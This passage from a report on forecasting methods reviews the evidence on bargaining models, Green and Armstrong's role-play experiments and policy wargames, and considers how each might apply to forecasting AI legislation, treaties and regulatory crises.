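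The Predictioneer's Game was least accurate on timing, as Bueno de Mesquita's model had been in his forecasts of democracy. Sprinz and Bueno de Mesquita expected talks on compensation for climate damage to run into 2016 or 2017, and talks on a rule for strengthening pledges over time to last well into 2017. The Paris Agreement, adopted in December 2015, covered both. The error scores measure only the outcome on each issue, so they don't reflect these timing errors.

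The game's 95 percent confidence intervals were also far too narrow. Only 3 of the 11 intervals published before the talks contained the scored outcome. They may have been meant to show only the spread of offers in the simulation, but Sprinz and Bueno de Mesquita used them to say which results were likely.

The Exchange Model's conditional warnings were also too pessimistic. Stokman and Thomson wrote that if negotiators dealt with the groups of issues separately, an agreement would be far harder to reach, and the number of issues that could block it would rise from three to nine. Negotiators apparently did treat money separately, and the countries reached an agreement anyway. The restricted version forecast the content more accurately but was more pessimistic about whether there would be an agreement, so accuracy on a treaty's content is little guide to whether countries will sign it.

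### Deciding what the countries had agreed

To score the forecasts, the team needed an outcome for each issue, so in early 2016 they asked 12 independent experts to place the final texts on the same scales. Six did so. On 8 of the 13 issues, their answers were more than 20 points apart. This disagreement was larger than the average error of most of the forecasts.

The small number of answers and the email format may explain some of this, but the texts were also vague, perhaps deliberately, since ambiguity lets every government claim victory. A member of one large negotiating team told the researchers that much of the next meeting, in Bonn in May 2016, was spent working out what the countries had decided in Paris.

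The researchers therefore scored the outcomes themselves. They did it twice, with nearly identical results, and listed the article of the agreement behind each score. They knew all the forecasts by then, including those from their own models, so independent judges who had not seen the forecasts would have been better. The scores show no obvious bias, since they favoured the experts.

A single scoring decision can change the results considerably. The Paris Agreement calls for a balance between greenhouse gas emissions and removals in the second half of the century. The team reasonably counted that as a goal of zero net emissions by 2100, which scores 80, but a stricter judge might have counted it as only a qualitative goal, which scores 20. That change would lower the mean error of the experts' average from 14.9 to 12.3 and raise the restricted Exchange Model's from 18.6 to 23.2, widening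 the gap between them from about 4 points to 11.

An AI treaty could easily be just as vague. If it required "appropriate" testing of advanced models, one judge might place it near voluntary promises and another near outside audits. Before the talks begin, a forecaster should choose the judges and write down what treaty wording would count as each point on the scale.

### Copenhagen and later talks

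Two members of the team had already forecast the previous attempt at a global deal, the Copenhagen summit of December 2009. That August, Grist's *The computer has spoken* (2009) reported that Bueno de Mesquita had modelled the talks and expected them to fail, with most countries going back on firm targets. Stokman used the Exchange Model to predict that two issues would block a full agreement: whether to extend the Kyoto Protocol, the existing climate treaty, and whether developing countries would have to make emission cuts that others could verify.

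Both forecasts were right about the overall result. The summit produced the Copenhagen Accord, which the conference did not formally adopt and most delegates considered weak, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009). These forecasts are better evidence than a success announced afterwards. But a forecaster who always predicted that countries would not agree to binding cuts would also have been right, so one summit can't show that the models added anything. Stokman (2015) also argued that a strategy based on his model could have produced a stronger treaty at Copenhagen, but nobody can test that claim.

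Bueno de Mesquita's next climate forecast was less successful. After the 2010 Cancún talks, he told Scientific American, in *Game Theory*, that a repeat of Copenhagen was likely at the end of 2011 and that governments would probably never conclude a major treaty to cut greenhouse gases. But the 2011 conference, in Durban, started the negotiations that led to a major treaty in Paris in 2015.

He had added that any such treaty would not work, because universal treaties either require little or lack credible enforcement. The Paris Agreement fits that description fairly well, since its national targets are not binding. The forecast was wrong about whether a treaty would be signed, but it might have been right about whether one would be enforced. Forecasts about AI treaties should separate these two questions.

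Grist also noted that Bueno de Mesquita had wrongly predicted that Bill Clinton's health reform plan would pass in the 1990s. That prediction is closer to forecasting whether Congress will pass the FRONTIER Act than anything in the Paris study, which assumed an agreement and scored forecasts of its contents.

It is hard to find published bargaining forecasts of later climate conferences or arms control talks that have been scored against the outcomes. Paris is therefore still the best evidence on how accurate such forecasts are for treaties, but it covers only 13 linked issues from a single conference.

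## Role-play by students: Kesten Green's conflict experiments

The models in the Paris study calculated how each party would respond to the others. In simulated interaction, people play the parties and negotiate. Kesten Green, the forecasting researcher who questioned the CIA's 90 percent figure, tested this method on real conflicts, with university students as most of the players. The players' decisions matched the real outcomes about twice as often as forecasts by experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions. Green worked closely with J. Scott Armstrong, a marketing professor at the Wharton School who had experimented with role-play since the 1970s.

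### How a session works

The organiser writes a description of the dispute and a short brief for each role. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, recommended about a page covering the parties' goals, their history and the decision they face. For a past conflict, the organiser changes the names so that players can't recall the ending. Players read their roles before they read about the dispute, because a role changes how people interpret the facts.

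In one of Green's cases, the Nurses Dispute, nurses had gone on strike because management offered them a much smaller pay rise than it had given to intensive-care nurses and junior doctors. For *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), Green formed 22 groups of five people, with two players for management, two for the union and one as a mediator. Participants put on name badges, introduced themselves in character and arranged their own meetings. If the two sides hadn't agreed after half an hour, they had to accept the mediator's help, a rule that mimicked a new employment law.

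Most groups took 45 minutes to an hour. Each player then picked the group's decision from a printed list of possible outcomes. Players who had run out of time marked the decision they thought they would have reached. Eighteen of the 22 groups chose the settlement that the real nurses and managers had agreed on.

The forecast is the share of groups that reach each decision. Armstrong recommended about ten sessions, with five using a different description of the situation in case the wording of one description steers the players. Ten sessions give only a rough probability. If seven of ten groups agree on a law, the share among a very large number of groups could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 93 percent.

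The method is fairly cheap. Green estimated that an experienced person needs about a week to write a good description, and that ten sessions with students then cost about as much as ten hours of an expert's time.

### Students against game theorists

Green e-mailed 558 addresses, mostly of members of the Game Theory Society, and 21 game theorists sent back forecasts. They received the same descriptions, roles and lists of outcomes as the role-players. Another group, mostly students, read about the conflicts and picked the outcome they thought most likely, without role-play. Across six conflicts, 64 percent of the role-play forecasts were right, compared with 37 percent of the game theorists' forecasts and 28 percent of the other group's. Picking at random would have been right 27 percent of the time.

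In one of the six cases, the role-players acted as the board of a drug company whose product, Panalba, government scientists wanted off the market. No one played the government or the patients. On this case, the game theorists were right 84 percent of the time and the role-players 76 percent. Armstrong left it out in *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment* because it did not simulate an interaction. On the other five, the role-players were right 61 percent of the time, the game theorists 28 percent and the unaided students 27 percent.

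Green had good reason to leave out Panalba, which Armstrong's 2001 chapter had already listed separately as a case without interaction. But he excluded it after seeing the results, and it was the only case in which the game theorists made the most accurate forecasts.

Two commentaries published with the study, one by Ido Erev, Alvin Roth and colleagues and one by Paul Goodwin, suggested that game theory might suit some types of conflict better than others. Green therefore looked up the kinds of real conflict game theorists had tried to forecast, such as companies' responses to a new competitor and disputes over shared resources, and added three new cases that resembled them. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) reported on all eight conflicts. The table gives the percentage of forecasts that were right.

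| Conflict | Random choice | Unaided students | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists Protest (Dutch artists and the government) | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| 55% Pay Plan (American football players and club owners) | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Distribution Channel (appliance maker and supermarket chain) | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telco Takeover (two American phone companies) | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
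| Zenith Investment (managers of a steel company) | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Personal Grievance (employee and employer) | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Water Dispute (Iraq and Syria) | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses Dispute (nurses and management) | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The averages are based on 354 forecasts by unaided students, 101 by game theorists and 105 from role-plays. An earlier working paper, Green (2004), *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, has almost the same results, with 32 percent for the unaided students and slightly more forecasts from the unaided students (357) and the game theorists (102).

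Few people had expected this result. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, managers and mediators how accurate each method would be. The median estimates were 50 percent for game theorists, 40 percent for student role-players and 30 percent for unaided novices.

### Where role-play did well and badly

In the Water Dispute of 1975, Syria was filling the reservoir behind its dam on the Euphrates. This cut the flow to Iraq, and both countries moved troops to the border. Saudi Arabia called them together to mediate. The players had to decide whether Iraq would declare war or bomb the dam, or whether Syria would release more water. Nine of ten groups correctly had Syria release water. Six of the eight game theorists and half of the unaided students were also right, so this was an easier case.

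Role-play did worst on the Artists Protest. Dutch artists who could not sell their work occupied part of a major museum to demand government support, and the government gave in. Only 29 percent of the role-plays ended that way. Green counted 13 of the 14 role-play decisions as either the actual outcome or similar to it, so a forecaster relying on the role-plays would have expected concessions but underestimated them. The game theorists most often chose a weaker compromise.

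In the Telco Takeover, the phone company CenturyTel offered to sell its mobile business to Alltel, which instead tried to buy the whole company. Alltel ended up buying just the mobile business. Four of ten role-plays predicted this, and none of the seven game theorists did.

Taking the most common decision for each conflict improved the results. The most common role-play decision was right in seven of the eight conflicts, and the game theorists' in three. Averaging the experts' forecasts in the Paris study gave a similar gain, but taking the most common decision only helps when individual forecasts are right more often than chance.

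The 55% Pay Plan is the only one of the eight conflicts for which Green and Armstrong report a forecast published in advance. In 1982 the National Football League players' union demanded 55 percent of the clubs' revenue. Armstrong's prediction of a strike appeared in the Philadelphia Inquirer on 8 July, and the players later went on strike for most of the regular season.

Role-play's accuracy in this case is less clear than the table suggests. Armstrong wrote that 60 percent of the role-plays led to a strike. Green counted the same 60 percent as matching the actual outcome, a long strike, although the options also included a medium strike, a short strike and no strike. Both descriptions can be right only if every strike in the role-plays was long. The game theorists scored 29 percent because they disagreed about the length, but 88 percent of them forecast a strike. They therefore did better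 than the role-players at forecasting whether there would be a strike at all, which mattered most to an insurance company that was selling strike cover to the players at the time.

### Thinking about a role, acting it out and looking for analogies

People often advise negotiators to put themselves in the other side's shoes. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking*, tested this advice on nine conflicts. They asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year undergraduates to think through how each party would see the situation and then forecast the decision. The experts were right 31 percent of the time and the undergraduates 33 percent, compared with 28 percent for guessing. Groups who acted out the same nine conflicts were right 60 percent of the time.

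Armstrong had found the same thing in a smaller study. He gave 48 pairs of people the role descriptions for two of the conflicts and asked them to discuss the decision from the parties' points of view. Their forecasts were almost identical to those of people who had not seen the descriptions. The gain from role-play therefore seems to come from the players interacting.

The dollar auction, a game made famous by the economist Martin Shubik, shows why it is hard to predict an interaction by thinking about it. Two people bid for a dollar, and the loser also has to pay their last bid. If one person bids 99 cents and the other bids a dollar, the first can bid $1.01 and lose one cent instead of 99. The other bidder then faces the same choice, and the bids climb well past a dollar. Few people expect this when they read the rules, but players soon do it.

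George Wright, who studies judgment and forecasting, offered another explanation in a commentary on Green's work, summarised in the student blog post *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016). People have been through many disputes of their own, and Wright suggested that they see how this experience applies only once they are caught up in a role. Neither explanation has much direct evidence, but both fit the failure of role thinking.

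Structured analogies also improve on unaided judgment and take less effort than role-play. Experts list past situations similar to the conflict being forecast, rate how similar each is, and match its ending to one of the possible outcomes of that conflict. An administrator turns their answers into a forecast, so that the experts can't bend the analogies to fit their own opinions. In Green and Armstrong (2007), *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, 46 percent of these forecasts about eight conflicts were right, compared with 32 percent for experts who used no method. In Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003), the figure was 45 percent, from 60 forecasts by experts working alone.

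Experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60 percent of the time, almost as often as role-players. The researchers may have noticed this subgroup only after seeing the results, so the figure could be too high. AI policy forecasters could apply this finding by asking a few people who have worked on similar bills, such as those regulating drugs or aviation, how those bills ended.

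### How much eight conflicts can show

The sample is effectively eight conflicts rather than 105 role-play forecasts. All the groups that played a conflict read the same description, apart from changed names in the Nurses Dispute, so a misleading description would bias all their forecasts. Green's significance test takes this into account. Role-play beat the game theorists on all eight conflicts, which would happen about 0.4 percent of the time (1 in 2⁸) if the two methods were equally good. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the choice of conflicts could still have affected the result.

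Armstrong acknowledged in 2001 that researchers may choose past conflicts because their endings were surprising, which puts unaided judgment at a disadvantage. Some of the results fit this pattern. In the Distribution Channel case, in which a supermarket chain agreed to help sell Philco's appliances, unaided students were right 15 percent of the time. That is less than half as often as random guessing, so something in the case must have misled them.

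Armstrong and Green checked for this bias by comparing easy conflicts with hard ones. If role-play helped only when the ending was surprising, it should have done little for the easy cases. In Green's test, role-play reduced the game theorists' errors by 49 percent on the four conflicts they found easiest and by 45 percent on the other four. Armstrong also removed conflicts from the 2002 set one at a time, and the error reduction stayed between 42 and 54 percent. These checks make it less likely that surprising cases explain the whole gain, but they don't test role-play on disputes that never interested a researcher.

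The experiments didn't include a baseline forecast that nothing changes. That forecast would have been wrong for at least four of the eight conflicts, because the artists got their support, the supermarket signed up, the steel company bought two new plants and the football players went on strike. Disputes that make the news or a casebook tend to end in some change, but most AI bills in Congress die, and these experiments give little idea how often role-players would let a bill die.

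One case outside Green's eight suggests that role-players can fail to agree. Armstrong was an editor of a journal whose royalty negotiations with its publisher broke down. When he later had people role-play the talks, 42 percent of the sessions ended without agreement, while only 12 percent of the people who gave an opinion expected that outcome. Most of the sessions still ended in a deal, though the real talks did not.

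The lists of outcomes also made forecasting easier than it would be in practice. Green wrote that, except for the Nurses Dispute and the 55% Pay Plan, the researchers compiled the lists after the conflicts had ended. The actual outcome was always on the list, which helped every method and so doesn't explain role-play's lead. A forecaster who has to write the list in advance may leave out what actually happens.

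The right answer also wasn't always clear. Green asked five people to rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, from 0 to 10, and in three of the conflicts no option got a 10 from most of them. By these ratings, role-play averaged 6.6, the game theorists 4.3 and random choice 4.1. Role-play's lead looks smaller here than the gap between 62 and 31 percent.

### Did the game theorists use game theory?

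Green defined game theory as whatever game theorists do when given a practical forecasting problem. The game theorists spent an average of about 40 minutes on each conflict. Five economics students read their explanations without knowing who had written them and rated how far each one applied game theory, giving an average of 2.2 out of 10. Forecasts whose explanations showed more knowledge of game theory were right more often (48 percent compared with 33 percent), but the difference was not statistically significant. Six experts had declined to take part because they thought game theory wasn't suited to the task.

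Green acknowledged in 2005 that there was no evidence his game theorists had built formal models, so game theory might not have been tested. His experiments are therefore limited evidence about bargaining models. Bueno de Mesquita's method calculates a result from interviews with specialists, and none of Green's game theorists did anything like that. Green's studies also don't include a weighted mean of the parties' positions, which would have been easy to calculate for conflicts such as the Telco Takeover. Role-play beat unaided experts by a wide margin, but there is no evidence here that it beats the simple average that did so well on EU laws.

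Another commentator, Gary Bolton, argued that people need game theory to design a role-play, according to the blog post on Wright's commentary. An organiser does have to decide who the parties are, what they can do and when the talks end. But Armstrong's rules require a good understanding of the dispute, not mathematics.

### Proponents as experimenters

Armstrong was involved in almost every stage of this research. He had run the role-plays for three of the eight conflicts years earlier. With the permission of the editor of the *International Journal of Forecasting*, he told Green that the journal would accept the 2002 paper if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers' substantive concerns. He then published a defence of the paper in the same issue. He has also promoted the method, writing in an article for Wharton's business website that in four decades of forecasting research he had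 never seen a method improve accuracy so much. Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya* recommended role-play and structured analogies to political and military leaders.

Green wrote the descriptions for the other five conflicts and briefed many of the players, so he could have influenced them unintentionally. Armstrong replied that people in experiments mostly try to look good rather than please the experimenter. The game theorists had the most reputation at stake, because Green published their names. Armstrong also argued that Green's design favoured the game theorists, since they had volunteered and presumably wanted game theory to do well, while many of the players were students in a class.

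These are fair points about the game theorists, but they don't address how knowing the outcome might influence the way an organiser writes a description. Green took some precautions. In the Personal Grievance case, he interviewed the three main people involved, and they commented on his drafts. The principal negotiators in the Nurses Dispute also cooperated, and the one he asked to suggest improvements called the description fair and accurate.

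The best remedy is for someone with no stake in the method to repeat the experiment. Armstrong asked for a replication by someone who believed in game theory, and Green made the same request in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), his reply to the commentators. Three years later, Green still knew of no research except his own and Armstrong's that compared reasonable methods on real conflicts. A team could now repeat the sessions cheaply with language models as players, but Green's eight conflicts would be a poor test for them. He put the materials online and named the real cases in print, so the models' training data may include how the disputes ended.

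### Which AI disputes resemble these conflicts

Armstrong expected role-play to work best when two parties interact directly, disagree and face a large change. He thought it would lose its advantage when there are many parties, and mock conventions at Washington and Lee University provide some evidence for this. From 1908, students there acted as delegates representing states and interest groups to predict whom the party out of power would nominate for president. Between 1936 and 1984, they picked the right candidate in 8 of 12 elections, the same number as opinion polls taken at the same time.

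Labour disputes over AI are the closest match to Green's cases. When Hollywood screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over studios' use of AI, a union negotiated with an association of employers, as in the Nurses Dispute. Contract talks between a defence ministry and one AI company would also fit, as would a settlement between a developer and a state attorney general. In each case, a few people decide and there are few possible outcomes.

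Role-play may also suit competition between a few AI companies. In the 1990s, the New Zealand electricity company Contact Energy had its executives play the managers of rival generating companies in a market that the government was about to reorganise. They didn't believe the result and ignored it, but a manager later told Green that the exercise had predicted what happened. This is one company's recollection, but it would be easy to run the same exercise on how three AI developers would respond to a rival's early release.

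Talks between the United States and China on AI resemble the Water Dispute in that both involve two governments and a threat. But Iraq and Syria, the parties to that dispute, were military dictatorships in which few people had a say, while an American negotiator has to satisfy Congress, the companies and the armed forces. A global AI treaty or an EU law involves far more parties than any conflict Green tested.

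The FRONTIER Act as a whole doesn't fit either, since hundreds of members of Congress will decide whether it passes, and many of them may never discuss it. A forecaster could still role-play one part of the process, such as a final meeting at which the House sponsors, the Senate negotiators and the White House settle whether states may add their own rules. Suppose seven of ten groups reach a deal, and the forecaster estimates a 20 percent chance that the bill reaches such a meeting. The chance of a law by that route is then 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 percent. The 20 percent would have to come from the record of similar bills, because an hour of student negotiation can't show whether Congress will hold the meeting.

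## Wargames: what tests of their validity have found

In a wargame, the players' decisions change the situation and they then have to deal with the result, whereas Green's role-players discussed a dispute that stayed the same. Wargames therefore suit crises that unfold over weeks, such as an AI accident or a race between two governments. According to the Hoover Institution's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023), organisers also use them to simulate natural disasters and assess economic cooperation. Armies have played wargames for two centuries, but people have seldom checked the results against what happened later.

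### How a policy wargame runs

Suppose officials hold a wargame to prepare for the Secretary of Commerce suspending a dangerous model under the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act. The Blue team usually plays the home government and the Red team its opponent, here the developer. Other teams could play the states, rival companies or China. A control group, often called the white cell, runs and umpires the game.

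In each move, every team reads a briefing, discusses what to do and writes down its orders. The developer, for example, might decide to sue and keep the model running abroad. The umpire compares the orders, decides what they achieve and describes the new situation, perhaps two weeks later in the game. After a few moves, the players discuss what happened and explain their choices. In a seminar game, a common type, players can propose any action, and the white cell (the group running the game) can add events that fit the game's purpose (Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Wargames to Address the Complexity—Scarcity Gap*).

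Umpires differ in how much freedom they have. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) uses three terms from the US Naval War College's handbook. A rigid umpire follows fixed rules and tables, often with dice. A free umpire relies on professional judgment. A semi-rigid umpire starts from the rules but may overrule them.

### Three kinds of validity

A wargame's validity depends on what people want to learn from it. Suppose 20 groups play the same crisis, and the organiser gives an emergency power to ten of them, chosen at random. If those ten groups end the crisis sooner, the game has internal validity to the extent that the power caused the difference. It has external validity if real officials and companies would behave as the players did. It has predictive validity if the results match what later happens in the world.

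A game can have one kind of validity without the others. A well-controlled experiment with an unrealistic scenario can have high internal validity but give officials no information about a real crisis. A single game with a biased umpire can match later events by luck.

Wargame designers have argued about prediction since the early Cold War. In the 1950s, two divisions of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that advised the military, built rival political-military games. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) traces the split to a disagreement over whether international politics was a science, predictable with quantitative methods, or an art that required judgment.

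Most designers now hold that games do not predict. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006), by Robert Rubel, who then chaired the Naval War College's wargaming department, gives the fullest defence of this view. Rubel argues that games suit problems in which people don't even know all the important factors. An engineer can calculate whether a bridge will stand because the formulas and materials are known, but thousands of accidents and other people's free choices affect the result of a war. He therefore calls what people learn from a game "indicative", meaning that it can reveal possibilities and likely links between cause and effect, but people need judgment to apply it.

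Some of what players learn is much more reliable. In a homeland security game, a state's emergency agency discovered that federal help would not arrive unless it made a formal request, which was also true outside the game. Players in a game about suspending an AI model might similarly find that nobody knows which official can order a cloud provider to shut the model down.

Even if Rubel is right, games still need to be checked against events. He accepts that knowledge from a game must be predictive to some extent to help anyone make better decisions. If officials make a threat because it made the opponent back down in a game, they are relying on a forecast, even if the game's designers don't call it one.

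### The Sigma games on Vietnam

The most famous case of players foreseeing a real war is Sigma, a series of secret games on Vietnam that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff ran between 1962 and 1967. Sigma II-64, in September 1964, tested a policy that President Johnson's advisers were considering, of bombing North Vietnam in gradual steps until it stopped supporting the insurgency in the South. The players included the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and the head of the Air Force, Curtis LeMay. As the US team increased the bombing, the North Vietnamese team kept supporting the insurgents. The final report, since declassified, concluded that the bombing was unlikely to break North Vietnam's will.

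The players reached their result before the United States began sustained bombing in March 1965. The bombing continued until 1968, but North Vietnam kept sending troops south, and by 1968 the United States had more than 500,000 troops in South Vietnam.

But the game may have added little to what officials could have learned without it. Earlier in 1964, a State Department study led by Robert Johnson had also correctly concluded that bombing North Vietnam was unlikely to work.

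One success is also weak evidence of how often the method is right, as with Bueno de Mesquita's forecast about Khomeini's successors. If the Pentagon ran 100 games in a decade, and each had a 10 percent chance of resembling later events by luck, about ten would look prophetic. Historians would write about those ten but not the other 90. Working out how often games are right would require a list of all of them, including the other Sigma games, with their results recorded before the events.

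Sigma also shows that a wargame can be accurate and still not change policy. *Operational Wargaming*, an article by the consultancy LECMgt, lists Sigma 64 as one of two games that historians cite as unsuccessful, probably because the policy went ahead anyway.

### Errors in declassified games

The historian John Curry examined a sample of professional wargames, from British War Office rules of 1896 to recent games about Ukraine, and found significant errors in them (*Professional wargaming*, *Simulation & Gaming*, 2020). The 1896 rules told officers that a frontal cavalry attack on artillery would bring heavy losses but "should not be considered impracticable", although the Charge of the Light Brigade had shown otherwise four decades earlier.

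Curry's clearest evidence comes from the rules of Cold War games about tank battles, written between 1976 and 1984. He looked up what appeared to be the same shot in different sets of rules. The chance of success ranged from 6 to 96 percent for a tank's gun and from 26 to 83 percent for an anti-tank missile. He did not compare these figures with real combat, but they differ so much that some must be very wrong.

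Other errors were omissions. Until the mid-1970s, a Soviet tank division had about 250 supply vehicles; by 1980 it had 1,500. Curry calculated that an invasion of Western Europe would have run out of supplies in about three days, but he found no sign of this problem in the NATO games he could check. Admiral Chester Nimitz said that the Naval War College's games had anticipated everything in the Pacific war except the kamikaze attacks. Yet the college's 1936 rules did not include Japan's long-range torpedo, because American intelligence didn't know about it.

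Curry chose his examples, and many games remain classified or lost, so nobody can calculate an error rate from his findings. His review is still better evidence than Sigma of how well wargames predict, because he looked for failures as well as successes. He thinks games are valuable for training despite their errors.

In a March 2022 blog post, *Ukraine 2022* (2022), Curry wrote that professional wargames before the Russian invasion had wrongly predicted that Ukraine would fall quickly. His own much simpler game, he said, came closer to the real pace. He attributed this to using historical rates of advance and assuming that fighting in cities is slow, whereas the professionals had used current intelligence. He acknowledged that he might just have been lucky, but his explanation fits the evidence on other methods, in which a simple rule based on past cases often did as well as a complex model.

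RAND researchers also compared their earlier games, which simulated a Russian attack on the Baltic states, with the invasion of Ukraine. The games were not forecasts of this war, but they relied on assumptions about the same army. Gentile, Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine*, found that Russian forces were worse equipped, trained and supplied than the games had assumed. Russia had also expected little resistance, while the games assumed that it would prepare seriously for a war with NATO. The researchers warned against assuming that Russia would make the same mistake again.

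### SIGNAL: 425 games about nuclear weapons

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and Sandia National Laboratories built SIGNAL, an online game with fixed rules and no umpire, to try to make games work as experiments. Three players each lead an invented country for up to five rounds, and two of the countries have nuclear weapons. In every round, players place tokens and face-down cards on the map to signal what they might do, and they can bluff. They then take turns carrying out some of those actions. They score points for infrastructure, resources and keeping their own territory, so a player can win without fighting.

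Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, used SIGNAL to study "tailored" nuclear weapons, which have a low yield or disable electronics. Some strategists argue that such weapons deter attacks, while others fear they make nuclear war more likely because using them seems less terrible. The study covered 425 games with 1,275 players. The two nuclear powers had only high-yield weapons in 209 of the games and also had tailored ones in the other 216.

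The tailored weapons made almost no difference to how often someone used a nuclear weapon. The published regression implies that this happened in about 73 percent of games, with or without them. But 425 games are too few to rule out a moderate effect, since the margin of error runs from a drop of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 8. Some players may also have waited for the final round, when nobody could retaliate. Without that round, the shares were about 61 percent with high-yield weapons alone and 66 percent with tailored weapons as well, a difference that was still not statistically significant.

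Reddie and Goldblum also ran a survey experiment, in which people read about a rival's new military base, a cyber attack and a nuclear threat, and advised their leader what to do. In the survey, tailored weapons did significantly increase the likelihood of nuclear use, so the answer depended partly on the method. The game may be more realistic because its players faced opponents who could bargain, bluff and strike back, but they also knew that they were competing for points.

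No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so no real event can settle which method was right. That record also makes 73 percent look far too high as a forecast. *Politically unthinkable?* (Michaels, 2024) asks why nuclear use happens in scenarios but not in practice, and whether scenarios leave out the political difficulty of deciding on it. Lakkaraju and colleagues, who helped to create SIGNAL, say they aim to detect how behaviour changes when conditions change, not to predict behaviour. For that purpose, players need not behave exactly as leaders would, but applying the result to real leaders still means assuming that they would respond to the change in a similar way.

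### Jacquelyn Schneider's cyber and nuclear game

Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at the Hoover Institution, used longer discussions and more experienced players. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on 115 teams, 580 players in all, who faced the same crisis at 11 locations, including Harvard, the Naval War College, Thailand and an online version. Each team of about five acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose neighbour had seized a disputed region. In a second scenario, the neighbour invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

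The organisers randomly gave some teams an "exploit", a way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system and probably stop it from launching. They also randomly told some teams of a "vulnerability", meaning that the enemy could do the same to them. The game had no opposing team or umpire. Each team wrote a plan, and its members then explained their reasons in a survey. The table gives the share of teams that put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario and that used nuclear weapons in the second.

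| Team's situation | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Several teams whose weapons were vulnerable held back because they doubted that the weapons would work, although many experts had predicted that a country afraid of losing control of its weapons would fire them first. Teams that could disable the enemy's weapons became more aggressive. Some vulnerable teams created a different danger by giving lower-level commanders or automated systems the authority to launch a nuclear strike.

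Only about nine teams used nuclear weapons, so the gap between 21 and 11 percent means little. The absence of nuclear use among teams without an exploit is stronger evidence that the exploit mattered. Half of the groups had one, and if it made no difference, the chance that all nine teams would come from that half is about 1 in 500. But the organisers deliberately described the exploit as more powerful than any such tool is likely to be, so people may treat a real, less reliable one differently.

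Players used nuclear weapons in none of Schneider's games in the first scenario, 9 percent in the second and 73 percent in SIGNAL. These figures depend too heavily on the scenario, the scoring and the players to be taken as the probability of nuclear war. Comparisons within one game are more trustworthy. Similarly, if eight of ten groups in an AI game ban a model after an accident, the forecast should not be 80 percent, but it is worth noting if bans become much rarer when one company offers audits.

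### Experts and other players

Officials usually want to see experts play, although experts cost more and have less time. SIGNAL drew its players from a campus laboratory, Amazon Mechanical Turk's paid online workforce and volunteers. About a third were unpaid members of the public, according to *Experiences with SIGNAL* (Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju, 2021).

Reddie and Goldblum found no significant link between how often nuclear use occurred in a game and how many of its players had a degree, a national security job or knowledge of nuclear issues. However, games with more players from national security jobs were significantly more likely to include high-yield strikes. Players who reported knowing about nuclear issues were somewhat less likely to be the first to use any nuclear weapon, though this result was only weakly significant. Players reported all of these characteristics themselves,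 and online players with security jobs may not act as cabinet ministers would.

Among Schneider's players, 56 percent had at least 15 years of professional experience, and about one in six was a nuclear expert. In a 2018 study of archived American political-military games, Reid Pauly found that senior players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. These games had less nuclear use than SIGNAL, but their rules also differed, so expertise may not be the reason. Testing this would require running the same game with both experts and non-experts. Lakkaraju and colleagues make a similar point, and add that non-experts can reveal strategies that nobody had considered.

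For an AI policy game, the type of expertise probably matters more than seniority. A player who has never dealt with export licences won't know how long they take to get. But Green's students forecast conflicts better than game theorists did, so famous players may not make a game more accurate.

### What can distort a game

The umpire has more influence than any player. Rubel notes that when umpires judge freely, they sometimes choose the result the organiser needs for the next move and then invent the events that lead to it. A game run this way can be good training, but it can't show who would win.

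Epstein used language models as umpires to measure how unstable such judgments can be. The models ruled on 378 scripted player actions from nine games, with the dice rolls held constant. When the same model judged the same actions again, 3 to 6 percent of outcomes changed under semi-rigid rules and 14 to 16 percent under free judgment. Human umpires may be more or less consistent. Epstein also found that one of the exercise's published results depended on only 15 rulings, so a few different decisions could have reversed it.

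Sponsors can also bias a game, since they pay for it and often want a particular answer. In the Naval War College's Global 2000 game, a few experts played the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed them to decide quickly. These quick decisions let the military players strike first and win decisively, and the official report praised fast, networked command. Rubel, who watched the game, thought the unrealistic leadership had invalidated this conclusion.

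Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese officers tested their plan in a wargame. Popular accounts criticise the umpires for bringing back a carrier that American bombers had sunk. Rubel thinks the umpires were right, because the hit came from a very unlikely dice roll. The worse mistake was to ignore a question raised during the game about what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet. The plan depended on surprise, and there was no time to write another.

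In *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), a working group of experienced wargamers recommended that sponsors play Red and never play Blue or act as umpires, and that independent reviewers check the design and analysis. An AI company that paid for a game about AI regulation could reasonably be asked to follow the same rules.

Players' assumptions about their roles are another source of error. Rubel observed that players tend to be more aggressive than real commanders, because no lives are at stake and they don't have to face what would happen after the game ends. Players on the opposing (red) side may also stop trying if the organisers forbid too many of their moves. In an AI game, players with a background in AI safety might play a company as more cautious or more reckless than it is.

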